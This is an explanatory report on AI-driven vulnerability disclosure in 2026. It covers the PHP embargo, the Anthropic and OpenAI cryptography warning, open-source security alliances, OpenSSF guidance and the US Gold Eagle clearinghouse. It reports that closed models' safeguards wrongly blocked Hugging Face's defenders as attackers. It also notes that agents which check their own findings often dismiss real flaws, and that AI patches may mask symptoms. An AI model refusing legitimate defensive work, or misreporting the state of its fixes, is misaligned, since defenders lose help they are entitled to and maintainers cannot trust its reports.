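Early notice helps the customers of large providers first. A company that filters traffic for many websites can add one rule that protects all of them, including small sites whose owners have never heard of the flaw, so there is good reason to tell it before others. A small business that runs its own server gets no such protection and must wait for the patch. OpenAI's rule of treating comparable organisations alike prevents favouritism between large providers, but it does not help the small business, which has nobody else to protect and may have no security staff.

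Giving maintainers the final say over who gets early notice reduces another kind of favouritism, because they are less likely than a security company to profit when one provider has protections ready before its competitors. But maintainers may not know which companies need notice, and they can't control access for anyone who learns of the flaw another way. Wiz, for example, knew about both PHP flaws because it had found them.

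The risk of a leak depends on how many organisations are told and how long each must keep the secret. Suppose each organisation has a 1 in 5,000 chance of leaking on any given day. If responders tell 10 organisations 60 days before the patch and another 100 only 3 days before, the chance of at least one leak is about one in six. If they tell all 110 at the start, it rises to nearly three in four. OpenAI's staged approach therefore makes sense, particularly if the first recipients are those that need the most time.

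This calculation probably understates the risk in the last few days before release. Companies start preparing updates and warning their staff, and outsiders can notice the activity. Even a vague clue may then be enough to find the flaw. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public hints about a flaw into a working exploit, so open-source projects need faster ways to patch and release. OpenAI warned that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability".

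Even if nobody leaks a flaw, someone else may find it. The older estimate of how often this happens implies about a 1% chance over two months. Wiz nevertheless found both PHP flaws independently, although Krazit's account, which draws on the PHP Foundation, mentions only Wiz's later role in verifying them. One case cannot establish a new rate, and PHP is a more attractive target than most software. Still, two months may have been too long, even though it was shorter than the usual 90-day limit.

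Zorz adds that the time available shrinks if widely available models are close behind those that find the flaws. OpenAI calls this time a "defender's window" in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, and also expects to find many more serious flaws in the coming months. A process that occupied maintainers, several companies and the White House for two months would be hard to repeat for each flaw. A permanent channel such as Gold Eagle, the US government's clearinghouse for software flaws, might make stage three easier, but maintainers would still have to write and test every fix.

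### Tying each disclosure to evidence and a human decision

Syed and Khan address the narrower problem of ensuring that each disclosure rests on current evidence and that someone with the right authority has approved it. AI can produce a convincing report faster than anyone can check it. After a human approves sending the report, the facts may change, or someone may add recipients the approver never considered.

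The proposed system stores the evidence for a flaw in a numbered revision and hashes it, much as Anthropic does in its public ledger. A human approval covers only that revision, one message and one list of recipients, and only for a limited period. If testers find that the flaw affects a different version of the software, for example, the evidence changes and the old approval lapses. The approval also lapses if anyone adds a recipient or rewrites the warning.

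The standard of proof depends on the action:

| Action | Evidence needed | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Private report to the software's maker | Credible observations, with any uncertainty stated | A responsible human reviewer |
| Adding a recipient | A reason to think the recipient is exposed, and a verified contact | Someone acting for the maker or coordinator |
| Public advisory | A reviewed text and current evidence | Designated human signers |
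| Emergency warning | A credible sign of urgency, with fewer technical details | A human on call |

The strictest form of verification requires separate organisations to repeat the test under three conditions. The sign of the flaw must appear in the vulnerable version, but not in a matched harmless test or in the fixed version. The harmless test guards against mistaking an ordinary crash for an attack, and the fixed version helps to show that the patch removed the cause. Two AI agents run by the same organisation do not count as independent. AI may summarise evidence, suggest recipients and draft fixes, but it cannot change an embargo, publish a CVE record or take the place of a human in approving a disclosure.

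Syed and Khan tested a small working version on 675 invented cases. It accepted all 25 valid ones and rejected all 650 that broke a rule. When they removed the requirement for independent organisations, it wrongly accepted 50. These results are weaker evidence than the totals suggest, because the cases were 25 variants each of only 27 situations, and the researchers wrote both the rules and the situations. The test showed that the program follows its rules, but it did not measure whether those rules make disclosure faster or safer, and the researchers do not claim that it did.

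The PHP maintainers did not use the system, and Syed and Khan do not claim that it would have prevented the early attacks. A recipient with full approval can still leak. The emergency warning could have been more useful, because a person on call could have responded to credible signs of exploitation with a limited notice, without releasing the full details or a revealing patch. A company in Chainguard's position would also have had someone to ask before acting alone.

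### The cryptography warning

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal agencies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The NSA protects the government's most sensitive networks and gathers foreign intelligence. The three agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice that day, the NSA alone described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both could be true if an attack is too difficult for most criminals but feasible for a foreign state, though the agencies have not said so.

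The NSA urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reported that the US had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency. The agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use, but saw no immediate threat.

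Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the warning referred to their work. They said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

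The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and began strengthening safeguards against using their models to develop similar attacks. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to the public'*, read the statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography was imminent. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that the findings do not break one widely used form of encryption. At least some of the weaknesses probably concern public-key algorithms, which let strangers set up a secure connection and check digital signatures, because the recommended remedy replaces those algorithms.

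Outsiders have little to check, because Anthropic and OpenAI did not publish even a hash of their findings that could later have proved what they knew in December. The British government's confirmation helps, but it learned of the discovery from the US. The Rupture Brief objected that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails was becoming the private property of two AI companies and the officials they consult. The NSA's intelligence role adds to this concern, because the same weakness may expose foreign secrets as well as American ones. The agency's public call to replace the affected cryptography is some evidence that it has put defence first.

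Anthropic had been much more open in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and another on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Publishing the attacks helped other researchers without putting anyone at immediate risk, because neither affected a system in use.

### Replacing a mathematical standard

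The PHP flaws were programming mistakes that developers could correct. A cryptographic algorithm can fail even when every line of code is right, because its security depends on the assumption that nobody can solve a certain mathematical problem in a reasonable time. A shortcut to the solution makes the algorithm insecure for everyone who uses it.

How serious a weakness is depends on how much faster it makes an attack. Suppose the best known attack on an algorithm would take ten trillion years on a certain computer. A method a million times faster would still take ten million years. One a trillion times faster would take ten years, and an attacker with ten such computers could finish in one year. The companies have not said how much faster their discoveries make an attack. Longer keys can sometimes restore security, but if researchers expect the attack to improve, it is safer to switch to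 an algorithm based on a different mathematical problem.

Work on replacements began long before these discoveries, because researchers knew that a large enough quantum computer could break the main public-key algorithms. NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. To adopt them, organisations first have to find every place where they use the old algorithms, including in products bought from others. They then add the new algorithms while keeping the old ones, because two computers can connect securely only if they support the same method. Many systems combine an old and a new algorithm during this period, so that an attacker has to break both.

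Digital signatures are usually harder to replace. Organisations need new certificates, which prove the identity of websites, and some devices accept software updates only if an old key has signed them. Bitcoin's signatures also rely on older mathematics, and it has no single owner who can change them. The companies have not said whether that mathematics is affected. Finally, an organisation has to switch off the old algorithms, or an attacker may trick a system into using them.

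Earlier official timetables allowed about a decade for this work:

| Plan | Intermediate targets | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, for national security systems, first published in 2022 | New purchases must support the new algorithms from January 2027 | 2035 |
| NIST, draft of 2024 | Discourage weaker versions of the old public-key algorithms after 2030 | Disallow all of them after 2035 |
| Britain's cybersecurity agency, 2025 | Finish planning by 2028 and move the most important systems by 2031 | 2035 |
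| Anthropic and OpenAI, for their own systems, December 2026 | Move critical systems earlier | First half of 2027 |

The two companies had planned to finish several years later, but their new target leaves them less than seven months. Few other organisations could move that quickly. An AI company runs mostly recent software and can update much of it centrally, whereas a hospital or power company may depend on equipment its maker no longer supports. The NSA's call to accelerate therefore matters most for systems that take longest to replace. It also matters most for information that must stay secret for many years, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later, even if the software that sent them has since been updated.

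Moving quickly to new mathematics is also risky, because researchers have had less time to attack it. The July result on HAWK is an example, although HAWK was only a candidate and the joint statement excludes NIST's finished standards from the December findings. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted after the HAWK result, thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking new algorithms, because the world is already choosing them. He made an exception for the case where AI undermines all the hard problems on which cryptography depends. Combining old and new algorithms is a sensible precaution against a weakness in only one of them.

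### Why the two secrets needed different handling

The PHP patch would reveal the flaws it fixed, so it made sense for the team to say as little as possible until the patch was ready and then get it installed quickly. Replacing a cryptographic algorithm reveals much less. The post-quantum standards had been public for two years before the December announcement, so adopting them gives attackers no clue to the new weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore ask everyone to act while keeping their methods secret.

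Even so, rival researchers learned from the announcement that there was something to find. The companies answered that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this work. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports this argument, although they did not say whether they found the same ones. If rediscovery is likely, silence would have delayed defenders with little benefit to them.

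The two repairs also depend on different people. For PHP, a small group of maintainers had to produce the fix, and the operators of millions of sites then had to install it. Better funding for the group might have prevented the two-year delay. No comparable group can repair the internet's cryptography. NIST has already supplied the replacement standards, but browser makers, cloud companies, equipment manufacturers and their customers all have to adopt them. A small organisation can do much of its part by installing updates, if its suppliers have made the change. It can do little about a device whose manufacturer has gone out of business except replace or disconnect it.

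## Industry alliances to support open-source maintainers

Large companies and the White House got involved with the PHP flaws, but most flaws go only to a project's few maintainers, who check and fix them in whatever time they have. Between May and July 2026, companies and foundations announced five alliances to share this work. Some aim to send maintainers checked reports with proposed fixes, while others repair old versions of software that the maintainers no longer support.

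### From worthless reports to too many valid ones

In January 2026 curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, stopped paying for reports of flaws because poor AI-written ones were overwhelming the project. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) describes how the problem then shifted from the quality of reports to their number. In May Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. By August the team behind the encryption library OpenSSL was getting about 70 reports and enquiries a month, up from about nine. If each took two hours to handle, the work would have grown from 18 hours a month to 140, close to a full-time job.

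Vaughan-Nichols reports in *IBM and Red Hat launch Project Lightwell* that Stenberg said curl was receiving security reports at twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. Such counts include duplicates, so they are a better measure of the maintainers' workload than of the number of new flaws.

ISRG's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), from the non-profit that runs the website-certificate service Let's Encrypt, dates the improvement in AI bug reports to early 2026. An AI report sent to a project in 2025 was probably worthless, while one sent a year later probably described a real bug, although it often misjudged the bug's severity. Valid reports take more of a maintainer's time than worthless ones, because each needs a fix as well as a reply.

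In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) argues that maintainers no longer owe outside reporters special treatment. Valsorda, who used to lead security for the programming language Go, taught new colleagues to answer every report promptly because reporters offered rare insight and kept it secret. Now maintainers and attackers can run the same AI models themselves, and the hard part is deciding which findings are real. Strangers can't make that decision for maintainers, who have no reason to trust their judgement. If Valsorda is right, an alliance that only finds more flaws adds little, and it also has to check and repair them and earn the maintainers' trust.

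GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, and its owner Microsoft tried this approach in a pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). The pilot fits the earlier evidence that maintainers fix a far larger share of carefully selected reports than of bulk ones.

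### Who pays and who does the work

The first large response came in March 2026, when Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI granted $12.5 million for open-source security. According to the news aggregator daily.dev, the money was for AI security tools designed around maintainers' needs and for help with triage. Two Linux Foundation bodies manage it: Alpha-Omega, a fund that pays for security work, and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which develops guidance and tools.

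The alliances followed within months:

| Alliance | Who pays | Who does the work | What it delivers, and to whom | Results made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightwell (IBM and Red Hat, May) | Subscribers, after a $5 billion commitment by the two companies | IBM and Red Hat engineers, with AI | Repaired software packages, including old versions, for subscribers | More than 6,500 packages |
| Athena (Chainguard, June) | Chainguard, which sells secured open-source software | Chainguard, with members who submit findings | Early fixes and temporary protections, mainly through Chainguard and its partners | 2,000 patches in 500 projects |
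| Akrites (Linux Foundation, June) | Members' fees and seed money from Alpha-Omega | Engineers lent by members, with each project's maintainers | Checked reports and fixes for the original projects, and so for all users | Thousands of reports received by August, but no count of fixes |
| OSERA (the financial sector's open-source foundation, June) | Financial institutions | Software companies and maintainers under contract | Repaired old versions, ready to install for members and as source code for everyone | Maintained versions of several Java and JavaScript components |
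| Open Secure AI Alliance (NVIDIA, July) | Members, who contribute technology | Members' engineers and researchers | Open AI models and security tools for any defender | Models, data and agent software, but no count of fixes |

Lightwell's and Athena's results are not comparable, because a package Lightwell has repaired may contain one fix or many, and a patch from Athena may never reach the original project.

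### Akrites as a single point of contact

Akrites has the broadest task. It aims to coordinate with a project's own maintainers to fix flaws before attackers can exploit them. The Linux Foundation launched it on 25 June with about 20 founding members, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Citi and JPMorganChase (Linux Foundation, 2026).

Suppose five companies scan the image library from the earlier example in the same week. Each finds the miscalculated memory size and describes it differently. Without coordination, the two volunteers have to read all five reports to realise they concern the same line of code, and the companies may meanwhile ship conflicting patches to their own customers. Under Akrites' plan, the companies would send their findings to a shared response team, which would recognise the duplicates, confirm the flaw and help the volunteers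 prepare one fix. The volunteers would then release it where the project normally publishes its releases, on their own terms.

Akrites's platform builds on VINCE, a system that Carnegie Mellon University developed in 2020 for coordinating disclosures. Akrites is adding language models to remove duplicate reports and draft patches, according to *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026). It plans to release the finished platform's code, which will let anyone use it. Christopher Robinson, the chief technology officer of both Akrites and OpenSSF, said in August that Akrites had received thousands of reports and that about 30% were duplicates. Robinson expected the platform to begin accepting automated reports in September, after a security audit. As of early December, Akrites does not appear to have announced that the platform has opened or how many flaws Akrites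 has helped fix.

Each member of Akrites must pay a fee and lend one to ten engineers, so about 20 members would provide 20 to 200 engineers. If Akrites had received 3,000 reports by August and 30% were duplicates, 2,100 would remain, or about 10 to 105 per engineer. A team of 200 could plausibly clear that backlog in a few months, but a team of 20 probably could not, especially since new reports keep arriving and the engineers first have to learn each project's code.

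Akrites' founders promise in their open letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, to judge success by patches deployed rather than published. This is the right measure, but it is hard to obtain because open-source projects usually do not know who runs their code. Akrites would need figures from software distributors and large operators.

The letter also describes an undisclosed flaw in a widely used package as "in effect, a weapon" and calls confidentiality non-negotiable. Yet a body that collects thousands of such flaws is a valuable target, and about 20 companies supply its staff. The founders reply that many companies already hold the same flaws separately, and that each additional holder makes a leak more likely. That argument holds only if members stop sharing the flaws elsewhere. Akrites also depends on its members to respect embargoes, and the PHP Foundation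 accused Chainguard, a founding member, of breaking one in October.

Some maintainers worried that Akrites would take control of their projects, because it offers to act as "maintainer of last resort". David A. Wheeler of OpenSSF answered on the Openwall (2026) security mailing list that this applies only when a critical package has no active maintainer. That condition will be hard to apply to projects whose maintainers are technically active but take months to reply.

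### Repairing the versions that companies still use

Large organisations often run versions of open-source software that are several years old, because upgrading could break the applications built on them. Volunteers tend to fix only recent versions, so an engineer has to adapt the fix to the older code, which is called backporting, and then test that nothing else has changed. Lightwell, OSERA and part of Athena do this work.

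Red Hat, an IBM subsidiary that sells supported open-source software, offers Lightwell as two subscriptions. Lightwell Network gives companies repaired and digitally signed packages, mostly for Java, Python and similar languages. Lightwell Clearinghouse Premier lets an organisation report a flaw confidentially and request a fix for the exact version it runs. Clearinghouse Premier is open only to financial firms at first, but IBM and Red Hat plan to add government, healthcare and telecommunications. Early adopters included Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Mastercard and Visa, according to ITPro's *IBM and Red Hat believe they have the answer*.

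IBM and Red Hat say that more than 20,000 engineers support the $5 billion commitment. That is about $250,000 per engineer, so a large part of the money may be pay for people the companies already employ. The companies expect the catalogue to grow from thousands of packages to millions, which would require AI to write and test most of the fixes.

Athena began with a request from banks. Quincy Castro, Chainguard's security chief, told Poireault that banks had used advanced AI models to find flaws they were not equipped to fix. Members now submit such findings to a shared pool, where Chainguard and its partners remove duplicates and build patches. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainguard, JPMorgan, BNY Team Up to Secure Open Source from AI Threats* lists Cisco, Cloudflare and Docker among the founding members. Partners can also block attacks on a flaw in network traffic before it becomes public,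 according to Help Net Security's *The Chainguard Athena coalition already shipped 2,000 patches*. This protects some organisations that cannot install a patch quickly.

Chainguard says in *Expanding Athena* that fixes reached the original projects for only about 6% of the findings from one major, unnamed programme. It thinks even good coordination might reach only half of the projects, because many maintainers have moved on or stopped answering. Athena therefore hands its findings to Akrites for the last stage.

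OSERA, the Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance, belongs to FINOS, the Linux Foundation's forum for the financial sector. Banks tend to use the same old components, so they can pay once for a fix that all of them need. The Linux Foundation's *FINOS Announces Intent to Form OSERA* (2026) describes a pilot that included Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. In the pilot, the software company Moderne repaired old versions of four important Java frameworks, and three banks tested delivery of the repaired versions into their own systems. Each old version gets support for 12 or 24 months, which gives banks time to upgrade without letting them postpone it indefinitely.

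OSERA charges general members $15,000 to $90,000 a year, depending on their size. Premier members also decide which software to repair first. Nonmembers may use the repaired source code but must build and test the software themselves.

### Open models for defenders

NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used for AI, launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July. Its members want to find and fix software flaws using AI that defenders can inspect and run on their own computers. NVIDIA offers open models, training data and software that lets models act as agents. Its *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* argues that defenders need both open and closed models.

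Its main example is an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The site's defenders first asked closed commercial models for help, but the models' safeguards misidentified them as attackers and blocked their requests. They then stopped the attack with open models, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA launches 'Open Secure AI Alliance' initiative to improve cyber defense*. The case shows that safeguards can block defenders, though a developer could also reduce this problem by giving verified defenders special access to a closed model.

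The alliance also wants regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Many members would gain commercially from such a policy, including NVIDIA, which sells the chips that open models run on. StorageReview's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not join at the launch, although OpenAI and Google had just signed an industry letter supporting open-weight models. The alliance offers maintainers tools they can use without access to a restricted model, but no engineers to act on what the tools find.

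### The OpenSSF guide to finding and fixing flaws with AI

On 20 October 2026, OpenSSF (2026) published a free guide for developers who want to check their own software and for researchers who want to help them. It followed OpenSSF's May paper, *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026), which argued that AI mainly changes the speed of attacks, reports and fixes. The new guide sets out the steps in order: removing duplicates, checking each finding, deciding its urgency, fixing it, verifying the fix, reporting it, and then releasing and installing the update.

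Before reporting a finding, developers should confirm it in a step separate from the search. According to OpenSSF, an AI agent that searches and checks at the same time often finds reasons to dismiss real flaws. Developers should also run the search several times with different methods, since a single run usually misses something, and stop when further runs find nothing useful.

Repeated searches produce many descriptions of the same flaw, so it makes sense to remove duplicates before checking the findings. But a finder can't remove duplicates of reports it hasn't seen. Two companies that scan the image library in secret may both follow the guide and still send the volunteers the same report. Akrites is supposed to solve this problem.

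This order puts fixing and verification before reporting, so a finder who follows it will usually have a patch to attach. OpenSSF warns developers never to trust an AI-written patch without automated tests and human review. Such patches often treat a symptom instead of the cause, break a neighbouring feature or introduce another flaw.

How often this happens is disputed. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* reports a study by the security company 1Password of complex flaws that had to be fixed in several places. AI fully fixed 26% of them without materially changing how the program worked. In 53.9% of cases, it left the flaw open, created a new one or did both. Trail of Bits objected that the models were given some instructions to apply the wrong fix or not to test, and that the study did not use their highest reasoning settings. In its own review, Trail of Bits found that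 86% of the patches blocked the attack supplied with the test, but acknowledged that blocking one attack is not a full repair.

A third test, PatchBench, covered a wider range of flaws in C and C++ programs. It took steps to stop models from repeating memorised fixes, and checked that the programs still worked. AI agents succeeded about half the time. The best agent succeeded on 59% of tasks, and 67 of the 213 tasks were not solved by any agent. These results are probably the best guide to how well agents fix ordinary flaws in such programs, while the 1Password figure may better reflect the hardest repairs.

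These rates determine whether an attached patch saves a maintainer time. Suppose the maintainer could write a correct fix in four hours and half of all AI patches are correct. If checking a patch takes an hour, the maintainer spends an average of three hours, because half the time the patch fails and they must spend four more hours writing a fix. If checking takes three hours, the average rises to five and the maintainer would do better to ignore the patch. In general, a patch saves time only when the time to check it, divided by the time to write a fix, is less than the probability that the patch is correct. 1Password's researchers argue that checking a complex repair often requires as much understanding as writing it. A finder should therefore attach patches freely for small, local mistakes, but for complex flaws a good explanation and a working demonstration may be more useful.

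Under OpenSSF's remaining rules, developers should run the AI in an isolated environment, require human approval for risky actions and keep a way to shut it down. After each fix, they should add an automatic test to catch the flaw if it returns. OpenSSF also tells projects not to wait for access to the best models, since a reasonably good one can already find flaws with a short prompt.

### How voluntary guidance gains force

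The OpenSSF guide is voluntary, but the organisations that fund, buy and host open-source software can make similar rules hard to avoid. OpenSSF helps manage the $12.5 million in grants and could ask recipients to check and test AI findings as the guide recommends. Judging by Robinson's two posts, Akrites will probably also build similar steps into its platform.

OSERA, an alliance of software buyers, accepts a repaired package only if it meets the alliance's standards, which cover test reports, links to the original change and machine-readable statements of which flaws the package fixes. OSERA intends banks to apply the same standards to packages from other suppliers. Suppliers that want to sell to banks would then have to comply, even though no law requires it. OSERA also plans a standard record that banks could show European regulators as evidence that they have tested and installed a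 fix.

OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) argues that governments should act as both funders and customers, so that repairs get made and then reach the systems people use. A hosting platform such as GitHub could influence individual researchers more directly, for example by refusing private reports that don't demonstrate the flaw. Such a rule wouldn't cover reports emailed to maintainers. A project's main defences against those are to ignore them or, as curl did, to stop paying for them.

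### Fixes for paying customers

Lightwell and Athena have revived an old complaint that companies profit from volunteers' code while reserving the best protection for their own customers. When Akrites launched, even one of its founding members, the security company RapidFort, warned against fragmenting open source "behind proprietary walls".

Red Hat answers that it submits every security fix to the original project for review. That helps everyone if the flaw is also in the current version and the maintainers accept the fix. But a project may have nowhere to put a fix for a version it abandoned years ago, in which case only subscribers get a finished package. Chainguard says that when only old versions are affected, it gives everyone the patch files on the day of disclosure, and that Athena also protects non-members. Network rules protect some non-members earlier, but the others must wait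 for the patch and install it themselves. Giving customers fixes early also risks a leak, as in the PHP case.

OSERA's answer is stronger because it publishes the source code of every version it maintains. In *Introducing OSERA*, organisers Katz and Baran told banks that "private fixes help" but the ecosystem needs an open way of working. A small firm without engineers will still find the free source code less useful than the packages members receive.

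### Several bodies with the same job

In August, Albert Veli objected on the Openwall list that Akrites seemed to duplicate the work of a private list where Linux distributors prepare fixes together. Veli feared that parallel processes would split the community. The new alliances more clearly overlap with one another. Lightwell, Athena and Akrites all accept reports of undisclosed flaws, and Athena and Akrites also offer to maintain abandoned software. JPMorganChase has worked with all three.

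The organisers say that Athena builds early protections and passes findings to Akrites, which deals with the original projects, while OSERA gets repaired old versions into banks. The Open Secure AI Alliance says it builds on Akrites and OpenSSF, and InfoQ (2026) reports that Akrites complements OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega rather than replacing them. This division of labour could work, but secrecy makes it difficult. If a bank submits a flaw to Lightwell and an AI company submits the same one to Akrites, nobody will notice the duplicate unless the two bodies compare their confidential records. FINOS itself warned that separate repair efforts could create fragmentation and new forms of dependence on a few suppliers.

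### Money and maintainers' time

Tools and grants do not automatically give maintainers more time. John Bambenek, a security expert quoted by ReversingLabs, said giving projects cash was "no longer sufficient" and welcomed Akrites' plan to take administrative work off volunteers. The Rust Foundation, which supports the Rust programming language and is a founder of Akrites, complained that the industry had long taken maintainers' goodwill for granted. It joined because Akrites promised money and full-time help.

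Borrowed engineers can confirm reports, write tests and draft fixes. They are less able to decide whether a fix should be allowed to break programs that depend on the old behaviour, because that takes long experience of the project and authority over it. A security audit funded by the German government's Sovereign Tech Agency led to early signs of a flaw in PHP, but a decision of this kind delayed the fix. OpenSSF credits engineers on the PHP Foundation's payroll with making the intensive work of 2026 possible, and concludes that funders should pay for testing, decisions and maintenance as well as for finding flaws.

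If Akrites gets far more flaws fixed, the hospitals, banks and public agencies that use the software will have to install far more updates, often with no additional staff. In April the CNCF (2026), a Linux Foundation body for cloud software, predicted that a large volume of patches would strain the systems that release, approve and install updates.

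## Gold Eagle: the US government clearinghouse for software flaws

The private alliances can handle only the flaws their members choose to share. On 14 July 2026 the US government announced its own clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, which collects reports of AI-found flaws, removes duplicates, ranks the rest and tries to get them patched. Taking part is voluntary, and Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to fix a flaw. It will be useful only if companies trust it with confidential information and it has enough staff to act on it.

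### What Executive Order 14409 required

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. It gave agencies 30 days to do most of the cybersecurity work it required. The Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) had to prioritize defending its own networks. CISA had to issue directives to protect civilian agencies, which led to its June patching order. CISA also had to help operators such as "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" get defensive tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate.

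The order required the Treasury to form the clearinghouse "in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure" and to consult CISA, the NSA and the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. Under the order, the clearinghouse "coordinates and deconflicts scanning for software vulnerabilities", which means participants should avoid searching the same code for the same flaws. It also finds and validates flaws, and coordinates and prioritizes the work of fixing them and distributing patches.

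The order separately invites AI developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. It rules out using this arrangement to require licences for new models.

The order came with no new money. The White House (2026) said that Gold Eagle uses the government's existing authority and resources.

### The path of a report

Suppose a bank uses AI to find the flaw in the image library from the earlier example and reports it to Gold Eagle. Software should combine the report with any others about the same flaw, as Akrites also plans to do. Gold Eagle then helps check that the flaw is real.

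According to Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, a report that qualifies for coordinated disclosure becomes a case in VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) runs VINCE through its CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated disclosures since 1988. In VINCE, the coordinators can bring the library's two volunteers together with the browser company, the phone maker and the scanner manufacturer.

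The coordinators also have to decide which cases come first. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), an analysis by the law firm K&L Gates, says the center and CISA share a ranking method that doesn't use numerical scores. The recommended action depends on factors such as whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and how much harm an attack could do. A flaw in hospital scanners could therefore come before a photo-editing flaw with the same severity score.

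A White House official told reporters that industry and government engineers would then work together to fix the flaws (The Record, *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*). The image library's volunteers would still have to accept and release the patch. Gold Eagle would then tell software makers, agencies and infrastructure operators what to install. At launch, its administrators were still building a way to share information about flaws without leaks.

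The Record called the coordination platform "VINTS" but gave VINCE's full name. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* uses "VINCE", so "VINTS" is probably a mishearing from the press call. Akrites is building its own platform on VINCE too.

Accounts also differ on where reports arrive. An SEI spokesman told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE would take in the large volume of AI reports, whereas K&L Gates describes Gold Eagle as a separate platform that passes selected reports to VINCE. CISA's August guidance, quoted in the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), supports K&L Gates's account, since it describes Gold Eagle as the tool for AI-enabled reports and tells people with traditional ones to "continue to use VINCE".

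### Who runs it

| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| Treasury | Houses and leads the clearinghouse, with an apparent early emphasis on banks |
| CISA | Helps run Gold Eagle, sponsors VINCE and uses it for the government's disclosure programme |
| Department of War | Supports the clearinghouse, sponsors SEI and includes the NSA |
| SEI | Helped build the intake platform and operates VINCE |

The choice of the Treasury drew criticism. Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that researchers and software makers had trusted the CERT Coordination Center for decades and had working relationships with CISA, but had no such history with the Treasury. Alex Stamos, Corridor's security chief, objected that Congress had given this job to CISA before the administration cut the agency back. He would restore CISA's staff and partnerships instead.

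Involving the Treasury makes some sense because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, and the department already works with them. Its inexperience matters less if SEI and CISA handle individual reports, but it could be more of a problem when deciding whose flaws to address first, because a department that knows banks well may overlook flaws in a water company's equipment.

### From July to December

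The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun collecting and ranking software flaws. Its statement did not include the number of reports or patches, or name any participating companies. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) said Anthropic was expected to take part.

Two weeks later, K&L Gates found no official guidance on how to join, how the clearinghouse would protect confidential information or how it would choose priorities. CISA's fact sheet of 14 August explained how Gold Eagle relates to VINCE and said that Gold Eagle supplements private efforts and does not replace them. Cybersecurity Dive reported that month that the programme's value was still unclear.

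Moussouris urged the Treasury to set a baseline immediately, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped". As with Akrites, the most useful measure would be how soon users install patches, not how many reports arrive.

On 15 July, CISA and the NSA also joined British, Dutch and Japanese agencies in issuing more general guidance on good disclosure practice, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*.

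Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director who had presented Gold Eagle to the press and was its main public advocate, left the White House in November (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*). President Trump first named the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, as acting director, then decided to nominate Davies for the permanent post. Because a nominee cannot hold the same job in an acting capacity, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, took over temporarily (Geller, 2026, *US intelligence chief gets additional role as acting national cyber director*).

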